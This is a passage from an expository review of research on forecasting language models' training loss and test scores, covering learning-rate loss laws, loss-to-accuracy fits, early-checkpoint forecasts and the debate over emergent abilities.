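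The researchers repeatedly held out a fifth of the settings and predicted those runs from the rest. The average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 1.28 per cent for the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues and 1.81 per cent for the one from Tissue and colleagues. Guessing the average loss of all runs with the same model size and amount of data gave an error of 1.08 per cent, less than either of the older formulas. The held-out runs had the same model sizes and token budgets as the fitted ones, so the test did not involve forecasting a larger run.

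Opt-Laws outperformed the formula from Tissue and colleagues mainly at ranking settings. It picked a near-best setting in 94 per cent of held-out comparisons, while the formula did so in 74 per cent. The comparison puts the formula at a disadvantage, because Tissue and colleagues say that its constants hold only for one peak learning rate and one warmup length.

A separate rule predicts which runs will diverge, meaning that the loss rises sharply and never recovers. The rule compares the time spent above a critical learning rate with the length of the warmup. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed divergences and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. Xie and colleagues excluded diverged runs when calculating the error of their loss predictions, so the 0.50 per cent error applies only to runs that did not diverge.

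### Tests from 2026

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the forecast an outsider would make. For each of four learning rates, the researchers fitted a plain power law to a 2-billion-parameter model's loss over the first 120 billion tokens of training and extended it to about 200 billion. Three of the forecasts were close to the actual loss. The fourth run's learning rate was so low that its loss was still dropping steeply at 120 billion tokens, and the fitted curve kept dropping when the actual loss flattened.

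Forecasting is easier if the developer never lowers the learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) describes a training method that averages the model's parameters over time instead of lowering the rate on a schedule. The researchers discarded the first 5 per cent of a long run and used the next 10 per cent to predict the rest of the loss curve almost exactly. They fitted a simple curve in which the loss falls with the square root of training time, and they note that ordinary training doesn't follow this curve.

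*Puro-2B* (2026) applies the Multi-Power Law to individual runs, holding out the last 20 per cent of the loss measurements. It also tries replacing the nominal learning rate with an effective one for a selected group of weights. If the effective rate gives better forecasts, the loss depends on something slightly different from the learning-rate schedule the developer sets.

All of these runs are small by frontier standards. The largest run in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments used about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the usual approximation, less than a thousandth of the compute Meta used to train its flagship Llama 3 model. Marin's accurate forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP was based on finished smaller models, all trained with one recipe, so it does not show that anyone can forecast from a partial curve at that scale.

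### What breaks the prediction

Tissue and colleagues state their formula for runs with the same training and held-out data, model size, warmup, peak learning rate and batch size. Real runs often don't meet these conditions.

A late change in the training data is probably the most common problem. Bergsma and colleagues observe that most developers now add special data towards the end of training, such as mathematics, code or questions from benchmarks' training sets. They often do so while the learning rate is falling. Both changes can lower the loss, and the loss curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* forecasts the final loss on mathematical text from the early part of a run. One of its methods avoids the problem by fitting each combination of data mix, learning rate and compute separately. Separate fits don't help before the new data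 is added, because the earlier curve doesn't reflect its effect.

Repeated or memorised text causes a different error. Luo and colleagues assume that every step uses fresh data, so that training loss and held-out loss stay close. But Bergsma and colleagues found that in their larger models with 234 training tokens per parameter, training loss fell further than expected late in the run, while held-out loss stayed close to the prediction. A forecaster who checked only the training loss would have overestimated the models.

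Changing the batch size alters the constants in the Multi-Power Law and the optimiser timescale. Bergsma and colleagues show that when runs use different batch sizes but the same weight decay, their rescaled loss curves cross, so mid-run loss is a poor guide to which run will finish with the lower loss. Changing the learning-rate schedule makes the forecast less unreliable than this if the forecaster knows the new schedule, because the formulas accept any sequence of learning rates.

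Extending the token budget is harder to detect. If the developer in the worked example doubles the run to 100,000 steps and still lowers the learning rate over the last 10,000, the final loss is 2.525 instead of 2.577. The two runs have identical curves for the first 40,000 steps, so no analysis of that part of the curve could distinguish them. If the rate has already fallen, the developer has to raise it again for more training to be useful. The loss then rises before it falls. The formula from Tissue and colleagues reproduces this pattern because S2 shrinks as the rate rises.

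Restarting a run can introduce faults. While training a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues saw the loss rise after 90 per cent of the run. Comparing the curve with a smaller model's showed that the problem began at around 60 per cent, when they restarted the job on a different allocation of computers. The new set-up had triggered a numerical error in the code that calculates the loss. They fixed the error and resumed from before the restart, and the loss returned to its expected path.

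None of these loss formulas has a term for sudden spikes. Bergsma and colleagues note that developers still rely on judgement to decide whether a run has recovered from a spike or needs rewinding. Marin routinely improves its recipe during training. It started its 8-billion-parameter model without knowing the best recipe and planned to adapt along the way, and it later had to change the architecture of its 32-billion-parameter model mid-run. A forecast made halfway through such a run predicts how it would end if the team made no further changes.

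### What an outsider needs besides the curve

Besides loss and compute, a forecaster most needs the learning rate at every step so far and the plan for the rest of the run, including the total number of tokens. Without these, the forecaster can't calculate S1 or S2. The shape of the learning rate's decline matters less in a very long run. Xie and colleagues prove that, under their formula, the difference in final loss between a cosine schedule and one that stays constant before falling approaches zero as training gets longer, provided both schedules end at a learning rate of zero.

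An outsider also needs the loss curve of at least one finished run with the same recipe, because a run whose learning rate hasn't begun to decay doesn't show how large the final drop in loss will be. The finished run can be of a smaller model if its batch size, weight decay and tokens per parameter are known, since these determine whether its curve can be used to predict the larger model's. The loss should be measured on a fixed held-out text.

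Finally, the forecaster needs a dated record of restarts, returns to earlier checkpoints, and changes to the data and settings. The record has to continue until training ends, because the developer can extend the run or change its data after the forecast.

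## Experiments on predicting test scores from loss, compute and early checkpoints

A forecaster who knows a model's final loss still has to predict test scores from it. Most researchers train a family of small models and extrapolate to a larger one, as Meta did for Llama 3. A few use early checkpoints of a single run to predict its later scores. With either approach, some forecasts are within one or two percentage points and others are off by ten or more.

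### From compute to loss, then from loss to accuracy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They first fitted a scaling law that predicts loss on held-out web text from training compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. They then fitted a curve from loss to the average error rate on a set of tests:

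Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are positive constants. At a high loss the last term is close to zero, so the error rate is close to ε. As the loss falls, the last term grows and the error rate drops, with each equal reduction in loss lowering it by a little more than the one before. The curve is therefore steepest at losses below those in the fitted data, which is the range a forecaster needs to predict.

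Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tests, using models that took about a twentieth of the compute. The predictions had relative errors of 0.05 per cent for the model trained on RedPajama, 0.14 per cent for C4 and 2.94 per cent for RefinedWeb. If the true error rate were 40 per cent, the largest miss would be about 1.2 percentage points.

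The forecasts for individual tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26 per cent for RedPajama, 80 per cent for C4 and 82 per cent for RefinedWeb. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, it was off by 5 to 29 per cent. Errors on different tests presumably cancel in the average, so an accurate forecast of the average is little help in predicting one particular ability.

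Gadre and colleagues also chose tests that suited the method. They started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. Even on these tests, forecasting scores took about 11 times as much compute as forecasting loss. The models used to forecast scores took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total to train, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁹ for those used to forecast loss. When the researchers left the largest model out of the score fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent.

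In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used these to predict how two much larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on individual tests. Training all the small models took about 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two larger ones.

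Like Meta, they replaced general loss with the loss on the correct answers to the test, which they call task loss. One HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running around. The task loss for this question is the negative log probability that the model gives to the right ending, in which the woman gets the dog wet and it runs away again, divided by the ending's length in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues predicted task loss from model size and training tokens, with a formula of the same form as the one from Hoffmann and colleagues. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

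Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0)))

L is now the task loss, and a, b, k and L0 are constants that differ from test to test. As models get stronger, their task loss falls and their scores rise from chance level toward full marks.

The forecasts missed by about 4 percentage points on average. On four of the eight tests, they were within about 2 points for both models, including MMLU, where they missed by 0.6 and 0.3 points. But on ARC-Challenge, the test in Meta's example, they were 10.4 and 11.1 points too low.

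These results depend on how the researchers posed the questions. They scored each possible answer separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Exams usually list the options and ask for a letter. In that format, models score at chance until they have several billion parameters, so the small models' scores were no use for forecasting. To forecast MMLU scores in the lettered format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints of the target models, from roughly the first quarter of the larger model's run and the first half of the smaller one's. The forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but they required 25 to 50 per cent of the compute needed to train the model.

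### Why errors grow in the second step

The curve from task loss to accuracy can be very steep, so a small error in predicted task loss may become a large error in predicted accuracy. The steepness varies by test. Based on the constants that Bhagia and colleagues published, an error of 0.01 in task loss shifts the predicted accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on HellaSwag, but by at most 0.6 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The HellaSwag forecast turned out well because the predicted task loss was at most 1.2 per cent off. For ARC-Challenge, it was off by 7 per cent for one model and 9 per cent for the other.

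Task loss also ignores the wrong answers, even though a model gets a question right only if the correct answer scores higher than all of them. Bhagia and colleagues tried a second measure that takes every option into account. It made the second step more accurate on average, but its values fall within such a narrow range that errors in the first step had a larger effect on the final prediction. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, an error of 0.6 per cent in the first step led to an error of 2.9 per cent in the PIQA score. On ARC-Challenge, an error of 4.7 per cent in the first step led to an error of 19.5 per cent in the score.

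A forecaster can get some warning of these failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each test's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. Tests whose loss fluctuated more tended to have larger errors when the researchers converted the target model's task loss into accuracy. Small tests are a particular problem, such as OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions compared with about 14,000 in MMLU.

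Bhagia and colleagues also predicted scores from loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss, and the results are encouraging for anyone who has only a general loss figure. The average error over the eight tests was 2.2 points for the smaller target model and 3.2 for the larger, compared with 3.6 and 4.2 using task loss. On ARC-Challenge, the errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points. The researchers still recommend task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have many questions and so give more trustworthy results. Their experiments covered only one architecture and one data mix, and fitting the second step required the test scores of every small model.

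### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

If errors compound between the steps, a forecaster might do better to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this at Apple with 130 training experiments, on models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, they fitted

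−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, Q is rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and full marks give 1. With four options per question, a raw score of 62.5 per cent gives a Q of 0.5, because it is halfway between 25 and 100.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and Q is 0.5. The negative logarithm of Q is then 0.693. Ten times as much compute divides this by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, which gives 0.437. Q therefore rises to 0.65, and the predicted raw score is about 73 per cent.

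The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for GPT-4, but it uses the logarithm of the overall score. It can therefore include problems that small models never solve, and it predicts the main score that developers publish.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict test scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tests, the forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Forecasts for the science and common-sense tests were mostly within 3 points. The forecast for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer, missed by 5.6 points. The forecast for LBPP, a programming test, missed by only 1.5 points, but the score was low, so this was a relative error of 13 per cent.

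On the researchers' own data, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent. The two-step method had an error of 6.7 per cent with a straight line in the second step and 6.4 per cent with an S-shaped curve. The researchers found that loss and accuracy were closely related in the fitted data, and they attribute the two-step method's worse forecasts to small errors in the first step that the second step amplified.

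Bhagia and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average miss rose above 30 points for both targets, and on one test the fitted formula's predictions did not change with model size. Differences between the experiments probably explain the disagreement. The merged formula had seven constants, and Bhagia and colleagues could fit it only to the final scores of 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to dozens of runs. Krajewski and colleagues also extrapolated across a compute gap of only 6.7 times, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of their small models. Neither result shows which method would do better across a 100-fold gap in compute with plenty of data.

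Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct law extrapolates reliably only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between tests. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those results were too noisy. The law also holds for only one data mix at a time. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance, a difference that compute alone cannot predict. They extended the law to different ratios of tokens to parameters by giving model size and data separate terms, and the extended law's predictions for held-out runs were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

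A law fitted to one developer's models may not work for another's. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) used two of Meta's Llama 2 models to fit a curve that predicts test scores from compute and prompt length. The curve predicted the largest Llama 2 model's scores to within about 3 points, but it underestimated the score of Google's small Gemma-2-2B on common-sense questions by 26 points.

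### How many tests scale predictably

Gadre and colleagues published results for all 46 of their original tests, including those they had left out of the average. Lourie and colleagues sorted these tests by how scores changed with loss. Their figure of 39 per cent for predictable scaling represents the 18 tests on which scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. The other 28 fell into five groups, in which scores got worse as loss improved, moved first one way and then the other, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

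The count of 28 irregular tests probably overstates how hard prediction is for a developer with larger models. In a second set of experiments with similar data, Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because the models' losses were too close together. The trend was clear in the results from Gadre and colleagues, which cover a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 tests may likewise become predictable over a wider range, but a forecaster at the start of a project has only the small models.

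Minor details of a test can also change its trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell irregularly in the first set of experiments but followed a clean curve in the second. The two sets used different model designs and question formats, and the first offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for a predictable trend in their own setup instead of relying on someone else's.

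The choice of held-out text matters just as much. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on a collection of programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher than the RedPajama models at the same loss. C4 consists of filtered English web pages, so a model trained on it can be good at English and still predict code badly. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, changing the held-out text reversed which training data looked better. Models that look strong for their loss on OpenAI's internal code could therefore look weak for their loss on English prose, or the reverse.

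### Models with the same loss and different scores

Loss can stand in for ability only if two models with the same loss have the same scores. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this, comparing over 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to nine tests, then changed one feature of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved.

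Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly. Model size, learning rate, optimiser and the length of the training passages made almost no difference. Changing how the model splits text into tokens usually had only a minor effect once the researchers corrected for it by measuring loss per byte. Llama-type and Mamba-type models lay on nearly the same curve, even though they process earlier text in very different ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same training data and similar losses will perform about equally well on tests.

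However, they measured performance by loss on the correct answers, which can improve while accuracy stays the same. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet the models' loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth curve. The finding therefore establishes a close link between two kinds of loss, but the difficult step of predicting accuracy from loss on the correct answers remains.

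*Small-Scale Experiments*, which has the same lead author as the sceptical study of the 46 tests, relies on this finding. It assumes that models with equal loss and identical training data have equal abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities are. A developer can then use loss to choose between two designs for the same dataset without forecasting any test score. The assumption does not help an outsider compare models from developers with different, secret datasets.

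There is also evidence that models with equal loss can perform differently on later tasks, even when they were trained on identical data. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues generated text from simple grammars and from another language model so that they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models with 2 million to 730 million parameters until the loss was close to that limit, then compared their performance after further training on a classification task.

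Three things changed the scores while the loss stayed nearly the same. Models trained for longer kept improving after the loss had levelled off, and larger models outperformed smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective designed to harm later performance did worse than normally trained ones, although their loss was just as good.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that many different parameter settings give a network the same predictions, but some produce more useful internal representations than others. As an extreme example, a look-up table with the correct probability of every missing word would have the lowest possible loss, but simple classifiers worked better on trained networks' internal representations than on those probabilities. The better models also tended to be in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The researchers prove that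 ordinary training tends towards such regions.

This counterexample is valid, but it comes from conditions that frontier models don't meet. Liu and colleagues studied models that fill in missing words, whereas frontier models predict the next one. The differences were also largest near the minimum possible loss, which they note was too expensive to reach on real text. For models well above that minimum, the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues is more relevant, and it makes the training data the main concern.

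### Forecasts within a single run

Forecasting from a model's own early checkpoints avoids comparing different models, since the data, design and developer stay the same unless the developer changes something mid-run. The most direct test of such forecasts is *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). It used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of pretraining OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run.

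They compared three predictors. The first was loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, converted into accuracy with the exponential curve from Gadre and colleagues. The second was compute, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the logarithm of the number of steps. The third was a new kind of measure they call a proxy metric.

Patel and colleagues calculated each proxy metric by running the model over a worked solution that a person or a stronger model had written for a test question. At each token, they recorded how well the model's predictions matched the solution, for example whether the next token was among the model's five most likely. They used written solutions because a model may give a high probability to the next step of a correct solution before it can produce the whole solution. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as counting rare ones more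 heavily, to get 80 proxy metrics. For each test, they chose the metric whose trend in the first half of the early checkpoints best predicted the second half.

The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points of accuracy.

| Test | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
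| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metrics had less than half the average error of either loss or compute, and were the best predictor on five of the ten tests. Loss was best on SocialIQA, ARC-Easy and PIQA, and compute on BoolQ and OpenBookQA. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable even on the tests where it was less accurate. That description is fair for BoolQ, SocialIQA and PIQA, but on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA the method missed by 4.9 and 6.9 points, while a simpler predictor was almost exactly right. Each figure comes from a single final checkpoint, so some of the near-perfect results may be luck.

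On HellaSwag, all three curves accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy within the first 80,000 steps, but the forecast based on loss was 9.4 points too high by the end of the run. The shape of the exponential curve may be partly responsible, since it gets steeper as loss falls, while real scores must level off before 100 per cent. The early data gave no reason to prefer another curve.

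The comparison may even overstate how well loss predicts accuracy. Patel and colleagues fitted curves from loss to accuracy and evaluated them at the final checkpoint, so the forecast seems to start from the model's actual final loss. A forecaster at step 80,000 would have had to predict that loss too. The same applies to the proxy metrics, but the researchers separately tested how well these extrapolate. On six harder reasoning tests, they used checkpoints up to step 350,000 to predict the metrics' values at about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 per cent of each metric's range over the run.

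Researchers also tested whether loss can rank finished models. They measured the loss of 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens of FineWeb, and compared it with the models' scores on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order by loss matched the order by score exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.36, and it was only 0.25 for graduate-level science questions and for olympiad programming.

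A weighted combination of the proxy metrics reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights, although Patel and colleagues needed some models' scores on four other tests to choose them. The low figure for loss is no surprise, because the models came from six families with different pretraining data and had been through six different kinds of post-training. The result is strong evidence against ranking developers' finished products by their loss on ordinary text, but much weaker evidence about base models that share the same data.

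### Using interim scores and the loss on each token

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast language models' test scores from the early part of a training run, instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 open training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The runs used 24 datasets and included scores on 66 tests at many checkpoints.

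NeuNeu predicts a model's test scores for the last 80 per cent of a training run. Its inputs are the scores from the first 20 per cent, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text. Hu and colleagues tested it on runs that were not in its training data, including runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters and of one with a different architecture. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy.

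The usual method did worse than NeuNeu even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss at every point, so a perfect loss forecast would not have closed the gap. The usual method's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeats of familiar runs with new random seeds. NeuNeu also predicted more often which of two runs would end with the higher score on a test, with 76.6 per cent correct against 63.7 per cent for the usual method.

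To find out where the improvement over the S-shaped curve came from, the researchers trained two more versions of the network. The first received only the interim test scores, with no information about loss, and achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement. The rest came from adding the probabilities of individual tokens. The second version received the interim scores and the average token probability, and did no better than the first.

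Models with the same average loss can differ in ways that affect their test scores. If one model has losses of 0.1 and 1.9 on two tokens and another has 1.0 on both, their averages are identical, but the first model predicts one token very well and the other very poorly. If the second token is the crucial step in a calculation, the models will score differently on mathematics. NeuNeu can use such differences because it receives a separate value for each token.

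NeuNeu and the proxy metrics both need information that a report of average loss and compute doesn't include. To calculate the proxy metrics, someone must run the model on worked solutions and read its probabilities for each token. NeuNeu needs interim test scores, and works best with token probabilities as well. A developer could supply all of this with little extra effort. It already calculates the loss on every token before averaging, and Hu and colleagues point out that recording the separate values only requires skipping the averaging.

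NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. The ranges that should have contained 80 per cent of the true scores contained 77.6 per cent, which is close enough to be useful. Most of the formulas that researchers fit to loss or compute give only a single curve, and Krajewski and colleagues name the lack of reliable error ranges as a weakness of their work.

### Small models and easy tests

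The models in these forecasting experiments are far smaller than frontier systems. Bhagia and colleagues extended their forecasts to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and the errors were larger than for the two smaller targets. That model took 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Meta used about 33 times as much compute for its flagship Llama 3 model in 2024. Patel and colleagues compared loss, compute and proxy metrics on only one 7-billion-parameter model, because few developers publish enough checkpoints for such a test.

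Most of the tests are also easy by current standards, largely short multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and everyday situations. Researchers choose them because forecasting from small models requires tests on which those models can score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues included written mathematics and programming, and their largest relative errors were on one mathematics test and one programming test. Hu and colleagues caution that tasks where a model has to write its answer may scale differently from the classification tasks they studied.

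None of these experiments forecasts how well a model will carry out a long task with tools, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer network. Patel and colleagues say they have not tried this kind of evaluation. Their ranking experiment included hard reasoning tests, but their forecast of accuracy from early checkpoints used only the easier tests.

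## Why test scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

Some larger models have succeeded on tests where small models all scored near chance, even though loss was falling smoothly throughout. A forecaster who extended the small models' flat scores would have expected the larger ones to fail too. Researchers disagree about the causes, and some causes would give forecasters more warning than others.

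### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Test scores can jump partly because completing a task can require getting many steps right. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. If its accuracy per step is 0.80, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time (0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). An accuracy of 0.90 gives 35 per cent, and 0.95 gives 60 per cent.

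If L is the negative logarithm of the accuracy per step, the chance of completing a ten-step task is e^(−10L). When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, L falls from 0.22 to 0.05 and the completion rate rises by 49 percentage points. When accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60, L falls by a similar amount, from 0.69 to 0.51, but the completion rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, a change that would probably not show up on a test with 100 questions.

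The same arithmetic magnifies forecasting errors. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.92 per step when the truth is 0.90 will predict a completion rate of 43 per cent instead of 35. Longer tasks magnify errors more. With 100 steps, an accuracy of 0.99 per step gives a completion rate of 37 per cent, while 0.995 gives 61. Real steps are not independent, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will complete more tasks than this formula gives.

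### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of cases from earlier research, many of them using few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples of the task. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models didn't improve until about 10²³ FLOP, so a forecaster relying on the GPT-3 results would have expected them to improve with less compute than they needed.

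A flat curve can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without such a redesign.

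Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the score goes from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. The expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p), which falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

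"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method causes these jumps, using GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped on the longer answers. When the researchers instead counted the changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right.

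More than 92 per cent of the jumps researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under exact match or a similar all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose by training image classifiers that improved gradually, then counting a success only when a model classified several images correctly in a row. Under that score, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They add that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of test, metric and model family that some jumps may be chance.

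Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that emergent abilities are impossible. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects that scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet, remain discontinuous after the change of metric.

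A more practical objection is that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer network either succeeds or fails. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

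The athlete's coach can measure the height of each jump and predict when the athlete will succeed. Barak argues that forecasters often lack such a measure, because nobody may know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. Even a perfect forecast of loss might then fail to show which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will solve. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that small models' loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks fell while their scores stayed near chance, but the researchers could not predict from this when the scores would rise.

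Both sides therefore accept that a model can improve smoothly and still pass a test suddenly. The metric argument shows that someone who measured the right quantity in advance could predict some of these jumps, but it is much less useful to someone who has only the average loss on general text.

### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions usually need only one step, so the ten-step arithmetic can't explain why their scores are hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the incorrect answer choices. They evaluated five families of open models on 12 benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute as the models in a family grew.

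For about 90 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions, compute had a correlation above 0.75 with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share of questions to 40 per cent. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

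Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a question with four options. Its top choice is correct if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6. Forecasting the score on this question therefore requires forecasting the probability of every option, and pretraining loss averages over far too much text to provide those probabilities.

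On several benchmarks, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute increased, presumably because better models are better at predicting plausible continuations, which include all the listed options. For any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer, but don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

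They also tried the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). It is continuous, and in the 2023 paper it had made some jumps disappear. But a smooth metric is not necessarily predictable, and here the Brier score did not restore the correlation with compute because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options.

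These correlations describe single questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel over a whole test, but averaging across questions must help somewhat, since researchers have forecast many whole-test scores to within two or three percentage points.

### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that some sudden improvements are real. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and ran 12 tests on a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese test of each kind. On those, all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved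 gradually.

Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so loss predicted the turning point better than size did. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the turning point also came at the same loss when measured by the probability that the models gave to the correct answer. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues found that before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, which a model that knows nothing can score on a four-option question by giving each option a probability of 0.25. The early improvement may therefore reflect only fewer confident wrong guesses.

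Part of the MMLU threshold may come from the lettered question format, which small models struggle with. Du and colleagues think question difficulty matters more, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

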